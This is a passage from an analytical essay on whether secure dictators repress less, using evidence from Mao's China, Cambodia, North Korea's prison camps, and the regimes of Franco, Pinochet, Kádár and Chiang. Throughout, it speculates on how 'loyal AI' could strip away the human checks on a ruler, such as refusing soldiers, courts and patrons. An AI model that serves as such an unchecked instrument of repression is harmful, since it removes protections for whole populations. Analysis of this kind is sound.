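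An invented example shows how this could starve the better farmers. Two villages of equal size each need 60 units of grain. One normally grows 100 units and gives the state 10, while the other grows 200 and gives 110, so each keeps 90. Both harvests then fall by a fifth, but the state still takes the same amounts. The first village keeps 70 units and the second only 50. Together they still have the 120 units they need, but people in the more productive village go hungry.

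A famine like this can happen without anyone wanting people to die. Meng, Qian and Yared think the rigid grain procurement system accounts for an important part of the famine, though not all of it. An AI that could count the real harvest would have let the government change its demands in time.

But Mao knew about the hunger by April 1959, when he circulated a report that about 25 million people in fifteen provinces had nothing to eat. That summer his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a private letter. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against officials with similar doubts. The state went on taking large amounts of grain, and the worst of the famine came afterwards. The leadership didn't make a serious retreat from the Great Leap until late 1960, after reports of mass deaths in Henan province.

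Ignorance therefore explains the beginning of the famine better than its second year. Mao probably didn't want peasants to starve, but he wanted the Great Leap to succeed and punished people who told him it was failing. An honest AI adviser could have given him the figures sooner, but he could have ordered it to stop. Herd is more convincing about the grain. The state took it to feed the cities and pay for industry, and a ruler whose machines produced plenty of food and industrial goods wouldn't have to choose between them.

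### How threatened Mao was in 1966

The famine damaged Mao's standing. He left more of the daily work of government to Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping, and in 1962 Liu told a large party meeting that human error had caused much of the disaster. Mao had also seen Nikita Khrushchev denounce Stalin, and Khrushchev's colleagues remove Khrushchev in 1964. He had reason to think his own colleagues might push him aside, or undo his work after he died.

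Mao Zedong began the Cultural Revolution in 1966 by calling on the public to reassert communist ideology. Students and workers attacked teachers, officials and people from formerly wealthy families. Stanford News (2019) describes a rebellion within the party state, in which party officials seized power from their superiors. Rebels had overthrown more than three quarters of city and county governments by the end of March 1967.

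A ruler afraid of losing office would hardly have encouraged this unless he trusted the army to protect him. Liu never tried to overthrow Mao. He gave way when Mao turned on him, and died in custody in 1969. Mao was probably safe in office but worried that his revolution wouldn't outlast him, and a guarantee of power for life wouldn't have eased that worry. Loyal AI might have, if he believed it would go on enforcing his wishes after his death.

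### Who did the killing

In *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (2014), the sociologist Andrew Walder tried to count the victims using official local histories, known as annals, from 2,213 cities and counties. His team recorded deaths only where the annals gave a number, and entered zero otherwise. They could link 176,226 deaths to particular events.

| Who caused the deaths | Deaths | Share of total |
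|---|---|---|
| Authorities, in the "Cleansing the Class Ranks" campaign | 96,109 | 55% |
| Authorities, in other actions | 34,269 | 19% |
| Rebels, fighting other rebels | 30,937 | 18% |
| Rebels, in other actions | 6,109 | 3% |
| Unclear | 8,802 | 5% |

The authorities caused almost three quarters of these deaths, although rebels took part in more than half of the events. Official accounts of the period stress the chaos that rebels caused, so the editors of the annals had little reason to exaggerate the authorities' share.

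Many annals left out deaths, so the true number was much higher. Walder found internal figures for 17 places outside Guangxi, a region with unusually thorough records. On average, the published annals for those places reported about 27 percent of the deaths in the internal figures. He took the death rate from annals that reported any deaths, applied it to the whole country and corrected for this gap, which gave 1.16 million. Applying the death rate from the internal figures directly gave 1.53 million. He settled on a range of 1.1 to 1.6 million, and Stanford News later reported his estimate as 1.6 million.

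In an earlier study, *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside*, Walder and Yang Su used 1,520 county annals to estimate that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died in rural China, a similar number were permanently injured and 36 million suffered some form of persecution. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what the annals omitted, but even 750,000 deaths would make this one of the deadliest political campaigns of the century.

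Most of the killing came in 1968, after the authorities had begun to disband the rebel groups and set up new local governments under military control. The "Cleansing the Class Ranks" campaign targeted people for their family background, political past or foreign connections. Some were executed, and others died under interrogation or by suicide. Walder concludes that the campaign went far beyond what restoring order required.

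Deaths rose as the state regained control, whereas a simple version of the claim that secure rulers repress less would predict a fall. But Mao's security wasn't the same as that of the officials who ran the counties. They had only just taken over and, like Stalin's police, could easily have feared that leniency would look like disloyalty. The case is therefore better evidence about Mao's aims than about how many people he would have killed without human agents.

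### Doctrine and fear in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, captured Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975. Within days they forced about two million people out of the city, telling many of them that American bombers were coming. They then abolished money, markets and private property, and put the population to work in the fields. About 1.7 million of Cambodia's 7.6 million people died by the time the regime fell in January 1979, according to the figures Walder uses. That is 22 percent of the population, compared with about 0.2 percent in China's Cultural Revolution.

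The Khmer Rouge had both ideological and security reasons to evacuate Phnom Penh. They saw cities as corrupt and wanted a nation of rural collectives. They also had few men to control a crowded capital where enemies could easily hide. But fear of an uprising doesn't explain why, after scattering any opposition, they kept people in the fields for almost four years.

Fear explains much more about S-21, a secret prison in a former school in Phnom Penh. Its staff held at least 12,000 people and killed nearly all of them. Most prisoners had served the Khmer Rouge themselves or were related to someone who had. Interrogators tortured them into confessing that they worked for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam, and into naming accomplices, who often became prisoners too.

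Pol Pot particularly distrusted officials in the Eastern Zone, which bordered Vietnam. Khmer Rouge raids had provoked a large Vietnamese attack in late 1977, and he blamed traitors for his army's defeats. In May 1978 he sent troops against the zone. Its leader, So Phim, killed himself, and the troops massacred officials and villagers. The purge drove some survivors to flee to Vietnam, and they returned with the army that overthrew Pol Pot.

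In *Genocidal Consolidation* (2020), Eelco van der Maat argues that rivalry among leaders explains mass killing after a revolutionary victory better than doctrine alone. A ruler who attacks a powerful colleague directly may provoke a coup. If he instead orders the mass killing of some other group, local security officials must help or refuse, which shows him whom they support. His rival's followers also get a chance to change sides, and he can remove the rival once the rival is weak. In Cambodia, Pol Pot took rice from the Northwest, a rival's region, and left people there to starve, though his doctrine would have allowed him to choose another region.

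If van der Maat is right, loyal AI would remove the reason for many such killings, because the ruler would have no powerful colleagues to weaken. Pol Pot might have had no use for S-21, but his doctrine would still have given him no reason to let people go home.

Pol Pot's deputy, Nuon Chea, later said that the Khmer Rouge had set out to transform society and failed because enemy spies sabotaged them. The political scientist Nam Kyu Kim quotes him in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2016) as evidence that fear for the revolution drove the genocide. Nuon Chea had an obvious interest in blaming spies. But his remark suggests that doctrine and fear are hard to separate, because he saw people who resisted the project, or merely failed at it, as enemies.

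### Revolutionary leaders in the statistics

China and Cambodia are famous because so many people died there, so they may not be typical of revolutionary regimes. The political scientist Barbara Harff studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to find out why 35 of them led to genocide or politicide, the mass killing of people for their politics. Mass killing was about two and a half times as likely where the ruling elite held an "exclusionary ideology", a belief system that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. But every country in her study was already in crisis, so the study can't show what such an elite does when it is safe.

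Kim also included years without mass killings. He studied 162 countries from 1955 to 2004 and classed leaders as revolutionary if they came to power irregularly and then radically changed their society. These leaders governed in 13 percent of the years he examined, but 18 of the 41 mass killings began under them. After adjusting for war, instability, income and other conditions, he estimated that the risk of a mass killing beginning in a given year was 1.3 percent under a revolutionary leader and 0.3 percent under any other leader.

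If those risks stayed constant for thirty years, they would add up to about 32 percent and 9 percent. Still, at least 67 of the 85 revolutionary leaders in Kim's data never began a mass killing.

Ideology made a large difference. Revolutionaries with an exclusionary ideology had about 7.5 times the odds of beginning a mass killing that leaders who took office by regular means had. Other revolutionaries had 1.8 times the odds of those leaders, a difference that could be due to chance. Kim points out that revolutionaries of all kinds often command unusually loyal armies, built up during years of fighting. They come closer than most rulers to having forces that won't turn on them. A loyal army may make mass killing easier, but these results suggest that it isn't enough without a doctrine that marks people out as victims.

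Kim also found that the danger was high just after a revolution, fell, then rose again after about six years in office, even though leaders had consolidated their power. However, he had only 18 cases spread over several decades, and the risk wasn't higher in every five-year period. Long tenure is also an imperfect sign of security. Mao had governed for 17 years when he began the Cultural Revolution, yet he was in a struggle with his colleagues.

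Van der Maat uses such cases to argue against ideology as the main cause. He reasons that a ruler who wanted to kill for his beliefs and also cared about surviving would deal with his rivals first and begin the killing when he was safest. Using data from 1950 to 2004, he finds instead that mass violence in areas a government already controls is closely associated with struggles to consolidate power. He also suspects that scholars may call leaders less radical because they killed fewer people, which would make ideology look like a better predictor than it is. His theory explains China in 1968 less well, because the killing peaked after Mao had defeated Liu.

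Results in this field can also depend on what researchers count. *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87* (2009) found that the two main datasets, one of "democide" and one of genocide and politicide, can give significantly different predictions. Harff and Kim both used the second. Their findings make it likely that exclusionary beliefs matter, but they don't justify applying a figure such as 7.5 to a future ruler.

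### Violence that makes a regime last

Revolutionary violence can also create the security that the relaxation claim starts from. Political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that radical governments provoke enemies by seizing property, attacking churches or threatening neighbouring states. The resulting wars destroy some of these governments, but those that survive tend to have a united leadership, a loyal army and no organised opposition left, and they can last for decades.

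Kim's data fit this account. Opponents or events removed about 40 percent of revolutionary leaders and about 70 percent of other leaders within five years, though the second group includes elected politicians who left office on schedule. China's communists survived their wars, but the Khmer Rouge provoked a stronger neighbour and lost power in less than four years.

On this view, a revolutionary ruler may look milder over time because few of the enemies he made early on are left. A fall in killing wouldn't prove that he had given up his aims. Loyal AI would give a ruler a reliable army without the years of war that usually produce one. He could begin a radical programme in the position that Mao reached only after decades of fighting, and resistance would not threaten his rule.

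### Remaking people without killing them

A secure ruler with such a programme might still not need violence. Mao's officials used terror to push peasants into handing over land and grain because they had few other ways to get them to do it. A ruler with capable machines could run the farms himself and make the old way of life impossible to continue. If he wanted converts, he could control every school and news source, and have an AI argue patiently with each doubter. If he trusted machines to finish his work, he could also spread it over generations, whereas Mao was 72 when the Cultural Revolution began and feared what would follow him.

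Persuasion might work for a doctrine about what people do or believe, though some people would presumably resist any amount of it. It works much less well for a doctrine about who people are. In Mao's China, children inherited their families' class labels, so a landlord's grandson remained suspect however sincerely he praised the party. A ruler who wanted a society without such a group could expel its members, confine them or stop them having children, and AI would make all of these easier. He might kill far fewer people than Pol Pot did and still destroy the group.

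He would also face fewer obstacles if he did decide to kill. Kim lists what usually holds leaders back, including foreign intervention, soldiers who refuse orders, revenge attacks and damage to the economy. *From Repression to Genocide* (Gates and Aydin, 2008) adds that institutional limits on a leader's power are particularly effective at reducing mass killing, while mass political participation alone makes it more likely. Loyal AI would remove most of these restraints. It could also remove a reason for sparing people. In 1951 Mao spared some condemned prisoners because he wanted their labour, which a ruler whose machines did the work would not need.

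## Testimony and satellite images from North Korea's prison camps

One family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Kim Il Sung founded the state, his son Kim Jong Il succeeded him in 1994, and his grandson Kim Jong Un took over in December 2011. All three kept camps for people they considered political enemies, and often for those people's relatives. If long rule made rulers secure, and secure rulers stopped repressing people, the camps should have emptied by now. This is hard to check because the government denies that the camps exist and lets no investigators in.

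### Who goes to the camps

The state has run collective detention camps since 1947, according to *North Korea's Political Prison Facilities*, a 2025 study by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), which the South Korean government funds. The first prisoners were landlords, religious figures and people who had collaborated with the Japanese colonial authorities. Kim Il Sung used the camps for members of rival party factions after an alleged plot against him in 1956, and later for anyone who seemed to oppose him.

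The state now also sends people to the camps for practising a religion, criticising Kim Jong Un, trying to defect or telephoning South Korea. Some offences are as minor as that of a hotel worker who became a political prisoner for failing to report a small tip from a foreign guest. The leader's instructions override written law, so officials can treat almost any offence as a crime against the state.

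Most of the camps, called *kwanliso*, are closed villages in the mountains. Camp 14, the most populous, covers 222 square kilometres behind a double fence, and its prisoners work in coal mines, small factories, farms and orchards. Camp 25 is more like an ordinary prison and holds offenders but not their families. Prisoners in some zones can leave after a fixed term, which was three years in one case. But Kim and colleagues found no confirmed release from a "completely controlled" zone.

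Imprisoning people for a relative's offence is known as guilt by association. In the 1990s it could extend well beyond the immediate family. Officials sometimes asked a prisoner's spouse to choose between divorce and the camp. Ahn Myeong-cheol, a former camp guard, said that divorce generally kept wives and daughters out, but that sons still had to go. By the mid-2010s officials were applying the rule more narrowly, and several escapees described families who went to a camp without their children. So many people had defected by then that it was difficult to lock up all their relatives.

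Relatives who stay free still inherit a political record. Under the *songbun* system, the police classify citizens by family origin and loyalty, which affects whether they can join the ruling party, serve in the army or go to university. A police manual from 1993 divides the population into "basic masses", "complex masses" and "remaining elements of the hostile class". It puts the families of political prisoners in the middle group, along with the families of landlords and merchants, although the state had taken the landlords' land decades earlier.

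### The UN investigations

The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) drew wide attention to the camps. According to VOA, the US government's overseas broadcaster, North Korea refused to cooperate, so the commissioners heard more than 320 witnesses in other countries. They concluded that the authorities were committing crimes against humanity in the camps, including extermination, murder, enslavement, torture and rape. According to the United Nations, they also found that the authorities deliberately starved prisoners to control and punish them.

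The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed another 314 victims and witnesses for its follow-up report, *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), which found at least four camps still operating. Escapees said officials were applying guilt by association less strictly and had released some prisoners' children and grandchildren. They also said guards in detention facilities were slightly less violent and prisoners could now file complaints, though many were afraid to. Outside the prisons, however, the government's control over people's lives had become the most absolute in decades.

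### Witnesses and satellites

Both investigations relied heavily on people who had escaped, and very few have escaped from the strictest camps. KINU's most detailed recent account of camp life comes from four former prisoners of Camp 18. That camp is unusual in that current prisoners live near released ones and ordinary residents, many of whom have mobile phones. Camp 14 is probably much harsher, but KINU still has no first-hand account of it. Its 2013 study cited the escapee Shin Dong-hyuk as a survivor of Camp 14, but he turned out to have come from Camp 18.

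Testimony also goes out of date, and fewer people have been able to cross the border since the government reinforced it. Rappler reported in 2014 that most potential witnesses were afraid to testify, even confidentially, because they had relatives still in North Korea.

Analysts can partly check testimony by searching satellite images for the fences, mines and schools that a witness describes, as Kim and colleagues did for Camp 18. But the images don't show how many people live in a house, and a bigger site may not hold more people. The grounds of Camp 25 grew by 72 percent between 2009 and 2010, according to Christian Today's *New Photos Reveal Shocking Horrors Of Life*, yet researchers still thought it held only about 5,000 people. NK News' *North Korea continues prison expansion as satellite imagery reveals 3 more sites* (2026) counted 13 prisons that had undergone major remodelling since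 2023, but experts cited in VOA's *North Korea's secretive prison camps* cautioned that construction alone doesn't prove the number of prisoners has risen.

### How many prisoners there are

Kim and colleagues estimated the population of the village camps by measuring the floor area of prisoners' houses on satellite images. They assumed that each household had 20 square metres and four or five members. Camp 14 has 141,600 square metres of housing, enough for 7,080 households, or between 28,320 and 35,400 people. For Camp 25, they allowed 2.58 square metres per prisoner, a minimum suggested in a South Korean court ruling. Their estimate for all four camps was between 53,729 and 65,708 people. These figures are less precise than they look, because they depend on the assumed household size. If the average household had six members, the total would be about 78,000.

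Other estimates are much higher. Taipei Times (2011) reported an Amnesty International estimate of about 200,000 prisoners. Daily NK's *N. Korean political prison population rises as cultural crackdowns intensify* (2025) cited an anonymous source who said that the security ministry had counted about 192,000 prisoners in six camps. Daily NK is a Seoul-based news site with informants in North Korea. Greg Scarlatoiu, president of the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, a Washington research group, told VOA that the number could be close to 200,000.

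| Date of estimate | Who made it | Prisoners | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Amnesty International | about 200,000 | Satellite images and former prisoners' accounts |
| 2013 | KINU | 80,000 to 120,000 | One standard for all camps |
| 2024 | KINU | 53,729 to 65,708 | Floor area, with a separate standard for Camp 25 |
| Early 2025 | Daily NK's source | about 192,000 | Reported ministry count |
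| 2026 | Daily NK's source | about 147,000 | Not given |
| 2026 | Greg Scarlatoiu | possibly close to 200,000 | His own assessment |

Three camps account for most of the gap between KINU's latest estimate and Daily NK's for 2025. Daily NK's source counted 33,600 prisoners in Camp 15 and 39,200 in Camp 17, both of which KINU considers closed. The source also put 31,900 in Camp 25, which would leave each prisoner there less than half a square metre of floor, too little to lie down on. NGA's *North Korea's Political Prison Camp 25*, a summary of an imagery study, puts the camp's population at 2,500 to 5,000. The source is therefore probably wrong about Camp 25, which is a reason to doubt the other figures too. Daily NK's total also fell by 45,000 in about a year, which is hard to explain unless a great many prisoners died or were freed, or the sources were guessing.

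### Which camps closed

Camp 22, in the far northeast, closed around 2012, and Camp 15 closed around 2019. Satellite images of Camp 15 from 2017 show a gate and guard post at the staff village. By December 2024 these were gone, and ordinary farmhouses stood where prisoners had lived. Daily NK's source says that the authorities reorganise camps instead of closing them, and transfer the prisoners. Many of Camp 15's prisoners could have been transferred even if the site is no longer a camp. Kim and colleagues presume that the government released a considerable number of them, but they have no count.

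They also attribute the lower total to deaths, fewer new arrivals and their own change of method. We can roughly separate the effect of the method by applying the new one to the 2014 housing. The five camps then operating had 371,036 square metres of prisoner housing, which gives an estimate of 77,000 to 95,000 prisoners, assuming that Camp 25's buildings haven't changed. Capacity therefore fell by about 30 percent in ten years, a large drop but much smaller than a comparison of the published estimates suggests.

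Even a real fall needn't mean that Kim Jong Un had become less repressive. Kim and colleagues doubt that Kim Jong Un wanted to improve human rights, and think Camp 15 probably closed because of international pressure. A ruler who closes a well-known camp to avoid criticism may still want lesser-known camps.

He can also bring a closed camp back into use. The authorities moved Camp 18 to a new site around 2006 and opened the old site to ordinary residents. In 2013 they moved those residents out and filled it with people linked to Jang Song-thaek, Kim Jong Un's uncle. The site is now part of Camp 14.

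### Jang's execution and the laws on foreign media

Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang executed in 2013 for plotting to overthrow the regime, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea operating 4 political prison camps with up to 65,000 detainees* (2025). Nobody outside the leadership can say whether there was a plot, but a ruler who kills his uncle two years after taking power and imprisons the uncle's followers probably doesn't feel safe from the people around him.

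According to OHCHR, purges of the government and army began in mid-2013, and several senior officials were reportedly executed in 2014 and 2015. Such executions then became less common. This fits the claim that secure rulers repress less, since by then Kim Jong Un had less to fear from insiders. It also fits the simpler explanation that he had already killed or frightened anyone he considered a rival.

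Ordinary people fared worse as the purges eased. A 2020 law banned people from consuming or spreading media from "hostile" countries, with penalties up to death. Before the pandemic, people caught with foreign films could often bribe their way out or get off with political lessons. Enforcement then became much harsher, and the authorities have publicly executed people for distributing foreign media. OHCHR attributes the stricter enforcement to better surveillance technology and greater determination. Having less to fear from his officials doesn't seem to have made Kim Jong Un treat the public more gently.

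But Kim Jong Un may have come to fear the public more. His talks with the United States failed in 2019, sanctions were hurting the economy, and by 2022 perhaps half to four fifths of the population had mobile phones. Foreign films also let North Koreans see how much better people live elsewhere. *OHCHR denounces deterioration of human rights in North Korea* (Picciolo, 2025) quotes an escapee who thought the crackdown was meant to remove even the slightest sign of discontent. If the escapee was right, Kim fears the public even though there is no visible opposition, but the escapee was inferring Kim's motive from what the police did.

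### What the camps are for

The most obvious purpose of the camps is deterrence. The UN commissioners called disappearances into the camps and public executions "the ultimate means to terrorize the population into submission" (South-North Development Monitor, 2014). If this preventive repression works well enough, there will be no protests that could explain it. Guilt by association strengthens the deterrent, since someone willing to risk his own life may not be willing to risk his parents' lives.

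North Korea's government denies that the camps exist, and some North Koreans know them only as closed-off areas. A government that wants to scare people would normally publicize the punishment, but perhaps this one doesn't need to. Neighbours notice when a family vanishes, and not knowing what happened may frighten them more.

The prisoners' work has some value, though Scarlatoiu has said it is hard to measure. It probably isn't the main reason for the camps, because the state gets unpaid labour more easily elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) found that the government also forces schoolchildren and state workers to work without pay, and it doesn't have to imprison them. Kim and colleagues think the camps use prisoners' labour to support themselves. If so, the labour reduces the cost of holding prisoners but isn't the reason for imprisoning them.

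Bureaucratic habit could also keep the camps open, since guards and officials depend on them for their jobs. Another anonymous source told Daily NK that Kim Jong Un had ordered officials to keep the camps running "even without prisoners". If that is true, he is deliberately keeping spare capacity, which would have been useful when he arrested Jang's followers. The closures of Camps 15 and 22 also show that officials don't keep every camp open out of habit.

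If the ruler became secure, the motive for imprisoning relatives that would be least likely to disappear is the belief that political guilt runs in families. This belief would explain why sons went to the camps when their mothers and sisters could avoid them through divorce. But officials have applied it inconsistently. They have spared some children, and some former prisoners of Camp 18 say they were later allowed to join the army and go to university. Officials who truly believed in inherited guilt would be unlikely to arm these people.

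According to VOA, the UN commissioners concluded that the regime has an ideological aim beyond protecting its rulers and "seeks to dominate every aspect of its citizens' lives". This description is close to Wintrobe's totalitarian ruler, who wants more power however safe he is.

Fear of insiders explains why Jang's followers went to Camp 14, but not why a hotel worker became a political prisoner over a tip. Loyal AI could make prison labour and purges unnecessary. A ruler who used camps to deter the public could also close them if he trusted the AI to stop a revolt. But a ruler who wanted total control, or believed in hereditary enemies, would still have a reason to keep them.

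### Whether the camps keep the family in power

The Kims' long rule could mean that they are secure enough not to need the camps, in which case keeping them is evidence against the claim that secure rulers relax. Or the camps may be the reason nobody has overthrown the family. Then the Kims have never been secure without terror, and their record is weak evidence of how a ruler whose security comes from something else would behave. North Korea has almost no open opposition and tens of thousands of political prisoners, which is what we would expect in either case.

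To tell these apart, we would need to see what happened if the government freed the prisoners and stopped threatening people with the camps, without adding other controls. If opposition grew, the camps had been helping to keep the family in power. If it didn't, a ruler who then reopened them would presumably have some reason other than staying in power. The closures of Camps 15 and 22 don't provide this test, because many of the prisoners may have gone to other camps, everyone else still had reason to fear arrest, and the government was tightening control of its borders and of information in the same years.

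We could also look at whether repression eased when something else made the ruler safer. Nuclear weapons are the closest example, since they make a foreign invasion less likely. OHCHR notes that North Korea carried out nuclear tests in 2016 and 2017 and that its crackdown on foreign media intensified from 2018. A ruler who mainly feared that his subjects would help an invader, as Khlevniuk thinks Stalin did, should have eased repression. But nuclear weapons don't protect a ruler from a coup or prevent his subjects from watching South Korean television.

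The most direct evidence would be the government's own records, like the orders and notes that historians found in the Soviet archives. Records of the decision to close Camp 15 would be especially useful. If Kim Jong Un first asked the security ministry whether closing it was safe, he was probably keeping the other camps because he thought he needed them.

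## Histories of dictatorships that became less violent

Francisco Franco in Spain, Augusto Pinochet in Chile, János Kádár in Hungary and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan all killed many people early in their rule and far fewer later. They offer the best historical support for the claim that rulers repress less once they are secure, because each of them stayed in office, so a milder successor can't explain the decline. But greater security may not explain it either, because by then they had also got rid of many of their opponents, and most of them had foreign governments to please.

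Other dictators ruled just as long without becoming less violent. *Deaths and Disappearances in the Pinochet Regime* (Freire, Meadowcroft and colleagues, 2019) compares Chile with other South American dictatorships. It finds that violence continued at a fairly even rate in Paraguay, where the regime had 424 victims between 1954 and 1989. General Alfredo Stroessner ruled the country for almost all of that time.

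### Spain after the civil war

Franco won the Spanish Civil War in the spring of 1939 and began punishing supporters of the defeated Republic. In Catalonia, summary military trials led to 3,362 executions, 86 percent of them (about 2,900) in 1939, according to ihr.world's *Summary Military Proceedings against Women*. The government executed 67 people in all of Spain in the 1950s and six in the 1960s, according to WordDisk's *Francoist Spain*.

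The figure for the 1960s seems to cover only executions by garrotte, an iron collar tightened around the neck. Capital Punishment UK's *The Garrote* apparently counts 67 garrottings from 1950 to 1974, and WordDisk's numbers add up to 66 if all six executions in the 1960s were garrottings. WordDisk's numbers would then leave out Julián Grimau, a Communist shot by firing squad in 1963. Even so, executions fell enormously after 1939.

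Franco killed most heavily just after he had won the civil war, when his enemies were least able to fight back. The journal article *A Spanish Genocide* argues that he was determined to punish Republicans for resisting him and ruled out reconciliation. Even Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, apparently found the repression shocking when he visited in October 1940, and advised Franco to win workers over instead. Catalonia's military courts alone handled nearly 70,000 cases. Salazar's dictatorship in Portugal convicted 18,714 people of political offences between 1932 and 1948.

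If Franco wanted revenge, the executions could have dwindled because he had taken it, and that motive would have faded with time whether or not he felt safe. He may also have wanted to deter another uprising, in which case the decline better fits the claim that rulers repress less once they feel secure.

Criticism led Franco's government to stop executions after 1966, but it resumed them in 1972. In 1974 it garrotted two men convicted of killing members of the security forces, and on 27 September 1975, two months before Franco died, it shot five more people. By then armed groups were attacking the state, and one had killed his prime minister in 1973. Franco had ruled for more than thirty-five years and no rival was close to removing him, but he still answered a new threat with executions.

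### Chile before and after the protests

Pinochet took power in a coup on 11 September 1973. Freire and colleagues turned Chile's truth commission report into a dataset of 2,398 victims, nearly all of whom died or disappeared. More than half, 1,274, were victims of the regime in 1973, mostly in the first two months after the coup.

The disappearances in the table come from a list in *Detained-disappeared in Chile*, a 1998 article in the left-wing Australian newspaper Green Left. The totals for 1980 to 1985 come from the English edition of the commission's report, published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), and may include people killed by opponents of the regime.

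| Year | Disappearances | All recorded victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 632 | 1,274 |
| 1974 | 279 | not given |
| 1975 | 85 | not given |
| 1976 | 136 | not given |
| 1977 | 35 | not given |
| 1978 | 11 | not given |
| 1979 | 1 | not given |
| 1980 | 2 | 15 |
| 1981 | 5 | 36 |
| 1982 | 0 | 8 |
| 1983 | 2 | 82 |
| 1984 | 3 | 74 |
| 1985 | 1 | 50 |

Pinochet had several reasons to kill fewer people after 1976. His secret police, the DINA, had killed the main leaders of the MIR, a left-wing guerrilla organisation, and up to 200,000 Chileans, about 2 percent of the population, had gone into exile. Foreign governments were also paying attention, and Amnesty International (1977) wrote that the government had taken several measures over the previous two years to repair its image abroad. In September 1976 DINA agents killed Orlando Letelier, an exiled former minister, with a car bomb in Washington,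 which made the agency an embarrassment. Pinochet dissolved it in August 1977 and replaced it with a new agency, the CNI.

Killing then increased again, with the number of victims rising from 8 in 1982 to 82 in 1983. During an economic crisis, powerful trade unions called the first national protest for 11 May 1983, according to *Memorias para construir la paz* (2021), a chronology by the Vicaría de la Solidaridad, the Catholic Church's human rights office in Santiago. Freire and colleagues describe the violence as retaliation for the protests, and it receded only in the last years before the return to democracy.

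Pinochet was in charge throughout, and his regime's violence fell when opposition weakened and rose when it revived. This is strong evidence that much of the violence was meant to suppress opposition. A ruler who killed mainly for enjoyment would have had less reason to stop in the quiet years, when his victims were easier to catch. But in 1982 Pinochet was still willing to kill and had fewer occasions to do it, partly because people remembered the killings of 1973. If loyal AI prevented every protest, a ruler like him might never kill again, but his subjects would still live under the threat that he could.

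### Hungary under Soviet protection

Kádár owed his position to the Soviet army, which didn't need Hungarians' consent. On 4 November 1956 it invaded to crush a revolution and put him in power. He had almost no organised support of his own, according to Rubicon's *Reprisals in Hungary, 1956*, and Soviet officials directed him from behind the scenes. Armed resistance lasted about a week, though workers' councils and local committees held out longer.

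On 26 November Kádár promised "life without fear". In December the government's new paramilitary force and Soviet troops fired on crowds in several towns, killing between 50 and 130 people in Salgótarján alone. The government then outlawed the workers' councils and introduced summary trials. The summary courts tried 513 people in a year and sentenced 70 to death. In April 1957 Kádár called for special tribunals to try and execute people he considered serious counter-revolutionaries, and said newspapers shouldn't publish the verdicts.

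The tribunals could impose a death sentence even when a prisoner had appealed only for a lighter one, and they could reopen finished cases. By October 1957 the authorities had executed 110 of the 180 people sentenced to death for their part in the 1956 uprising. That December, Kádár told colleagues they still hadn't managed the "physical annihilation" of the main leaders. Most trials were over by 1959, and the last execution was on 26 August 1961.

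In March 1963 Kádár announced an amnesty that freed 3,480 people. It excluded many of the armed fighters, and one man convicted in the last group to face execution died in prison in 1974. In exchange for the amnesty, the United Nations took the question of Hungary off its agenda, according to Hi-story Lessons' *János Kádár Proclaims General Amnesty*. Kádár also tried to win people over by raising living standards.

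A supporter of the relaxation claim can point out that Kádár was never as secure as a ruler with loyal AI would be. Soviet troops protected him from Hungarians, but Soviet leaders could dismiss him, and Rubicon reports that neighbouring communist parties had pressed the leadership to use force. Some of the executions may have been meant to satisfy them. A ruler with loyal AI would have no patron to satisfy. He also wouldn't need to release prisoners in exchange for acceptance abroad.

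### Taiwan and its secret police

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists lost the Chinese civil war and retreated to Taiwan in 1949. *Coercive Institutions and State Violence Under Authoritarianism* (Greitens, 2013) cites US diplomatic cables reporting the premier's admission that the secret police had arrested about 15,000 people for political reasons that year and 23,000 more in the first part of 1950, or about one person in 200 overall. Violence fell sharply by the mid-1950s, and in the last two decades of authoritarian rule the government executed almost nobody.

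Chiang himself doesn't seem to have mellowed. He took part in more than 4,000 of the 13,268 political cases in a government database, Taipei Times (2021) reported. He had intervened in 80 percent of the cases where a military court replaced its first ruling with a harsher one, according to the International Center for Transitional Justice. Judges also passed heavier sentences to please him. A more independent judiciary and a right to legal counsel, both introduced gradually in the mid to late 1950s, made punishments less severe, a government commission found (Taipei Times, 2021). AI that carried out Chiang's wishes directly would have removed the check that courts and lawyers provided.

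Greitens attributes the fall in violence to changes in how Chiang's police were organised. On the mainland, Chiang had mainly feared rival generals and warlords, so he kept several security agencies that competed with one another. In Taiwan these agencies, staffed mostly by mainlanders, suddenly had to control a population they knew little about, and they arrested and killed people indiscriminately. After his defeat on the mainland, Chiang had fewer rivals and worried more about the islanders. His son, Chiang Ching-kuo, brought the agencies under unified control and recruited Taiwanese into the party and its networks of informers.

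By 1979 a single agency in Taiwan had perhaps 80,000 informers, or one for every 132 adults, based on a former official's account. When the government released a political prisoner, two neighbours had to vouch for him and report on him weekly. This much information let the government target critics individually. In 1960 it imprisoned Lei Chen, a publisher who was helping to form an opposition party. Chiang Kai-shek asked which jail Lei would go to and which judge would try him, then chose the sentence himself. The head of the appeal court promised to reject Lei's appeal, and Lei served all ten years.

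Foreign pressure doesn't explain this change well. Greitens found that repression was worst while the US consul who objected to it most strongly was serving, and that violence fell under a more permissive successor. High-level American pressure over human rights didn't resume until the 1970s.

### Police built to prevent coups

Greitens compares Taiwan with the Philippines and South Korea to test a broader argument. A ruler who fears a coup divides his security forces so that no single commander can overthrow him, and recruits them from a narrow group he trusts. These forces are more violent because rival agencies try to outdo one another and officers with few ties to the public have less reason to hold back. The agencies also share little information and have few sources in ordinary communities, so they can't tell whom to arrest. A ruler who mainly fears a popular revolt is better off with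 one well-informed agency that can stop opponents early.

Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines in 1972 because he couldn't run for a third term as president. Greitens argues that he mainly feared a coup and elite rivals, so he divided his police and drew them from a narrower group. Torture became widespread after 1972. The government estimated that it had arrested 60,000 people in the first few years of martial law, though it released most of them within about a year. Arrests, disappearances and extrajudicial killings rose between 1975 and Marcos's fall in 1986, according to records collected by a Catholic organisation.

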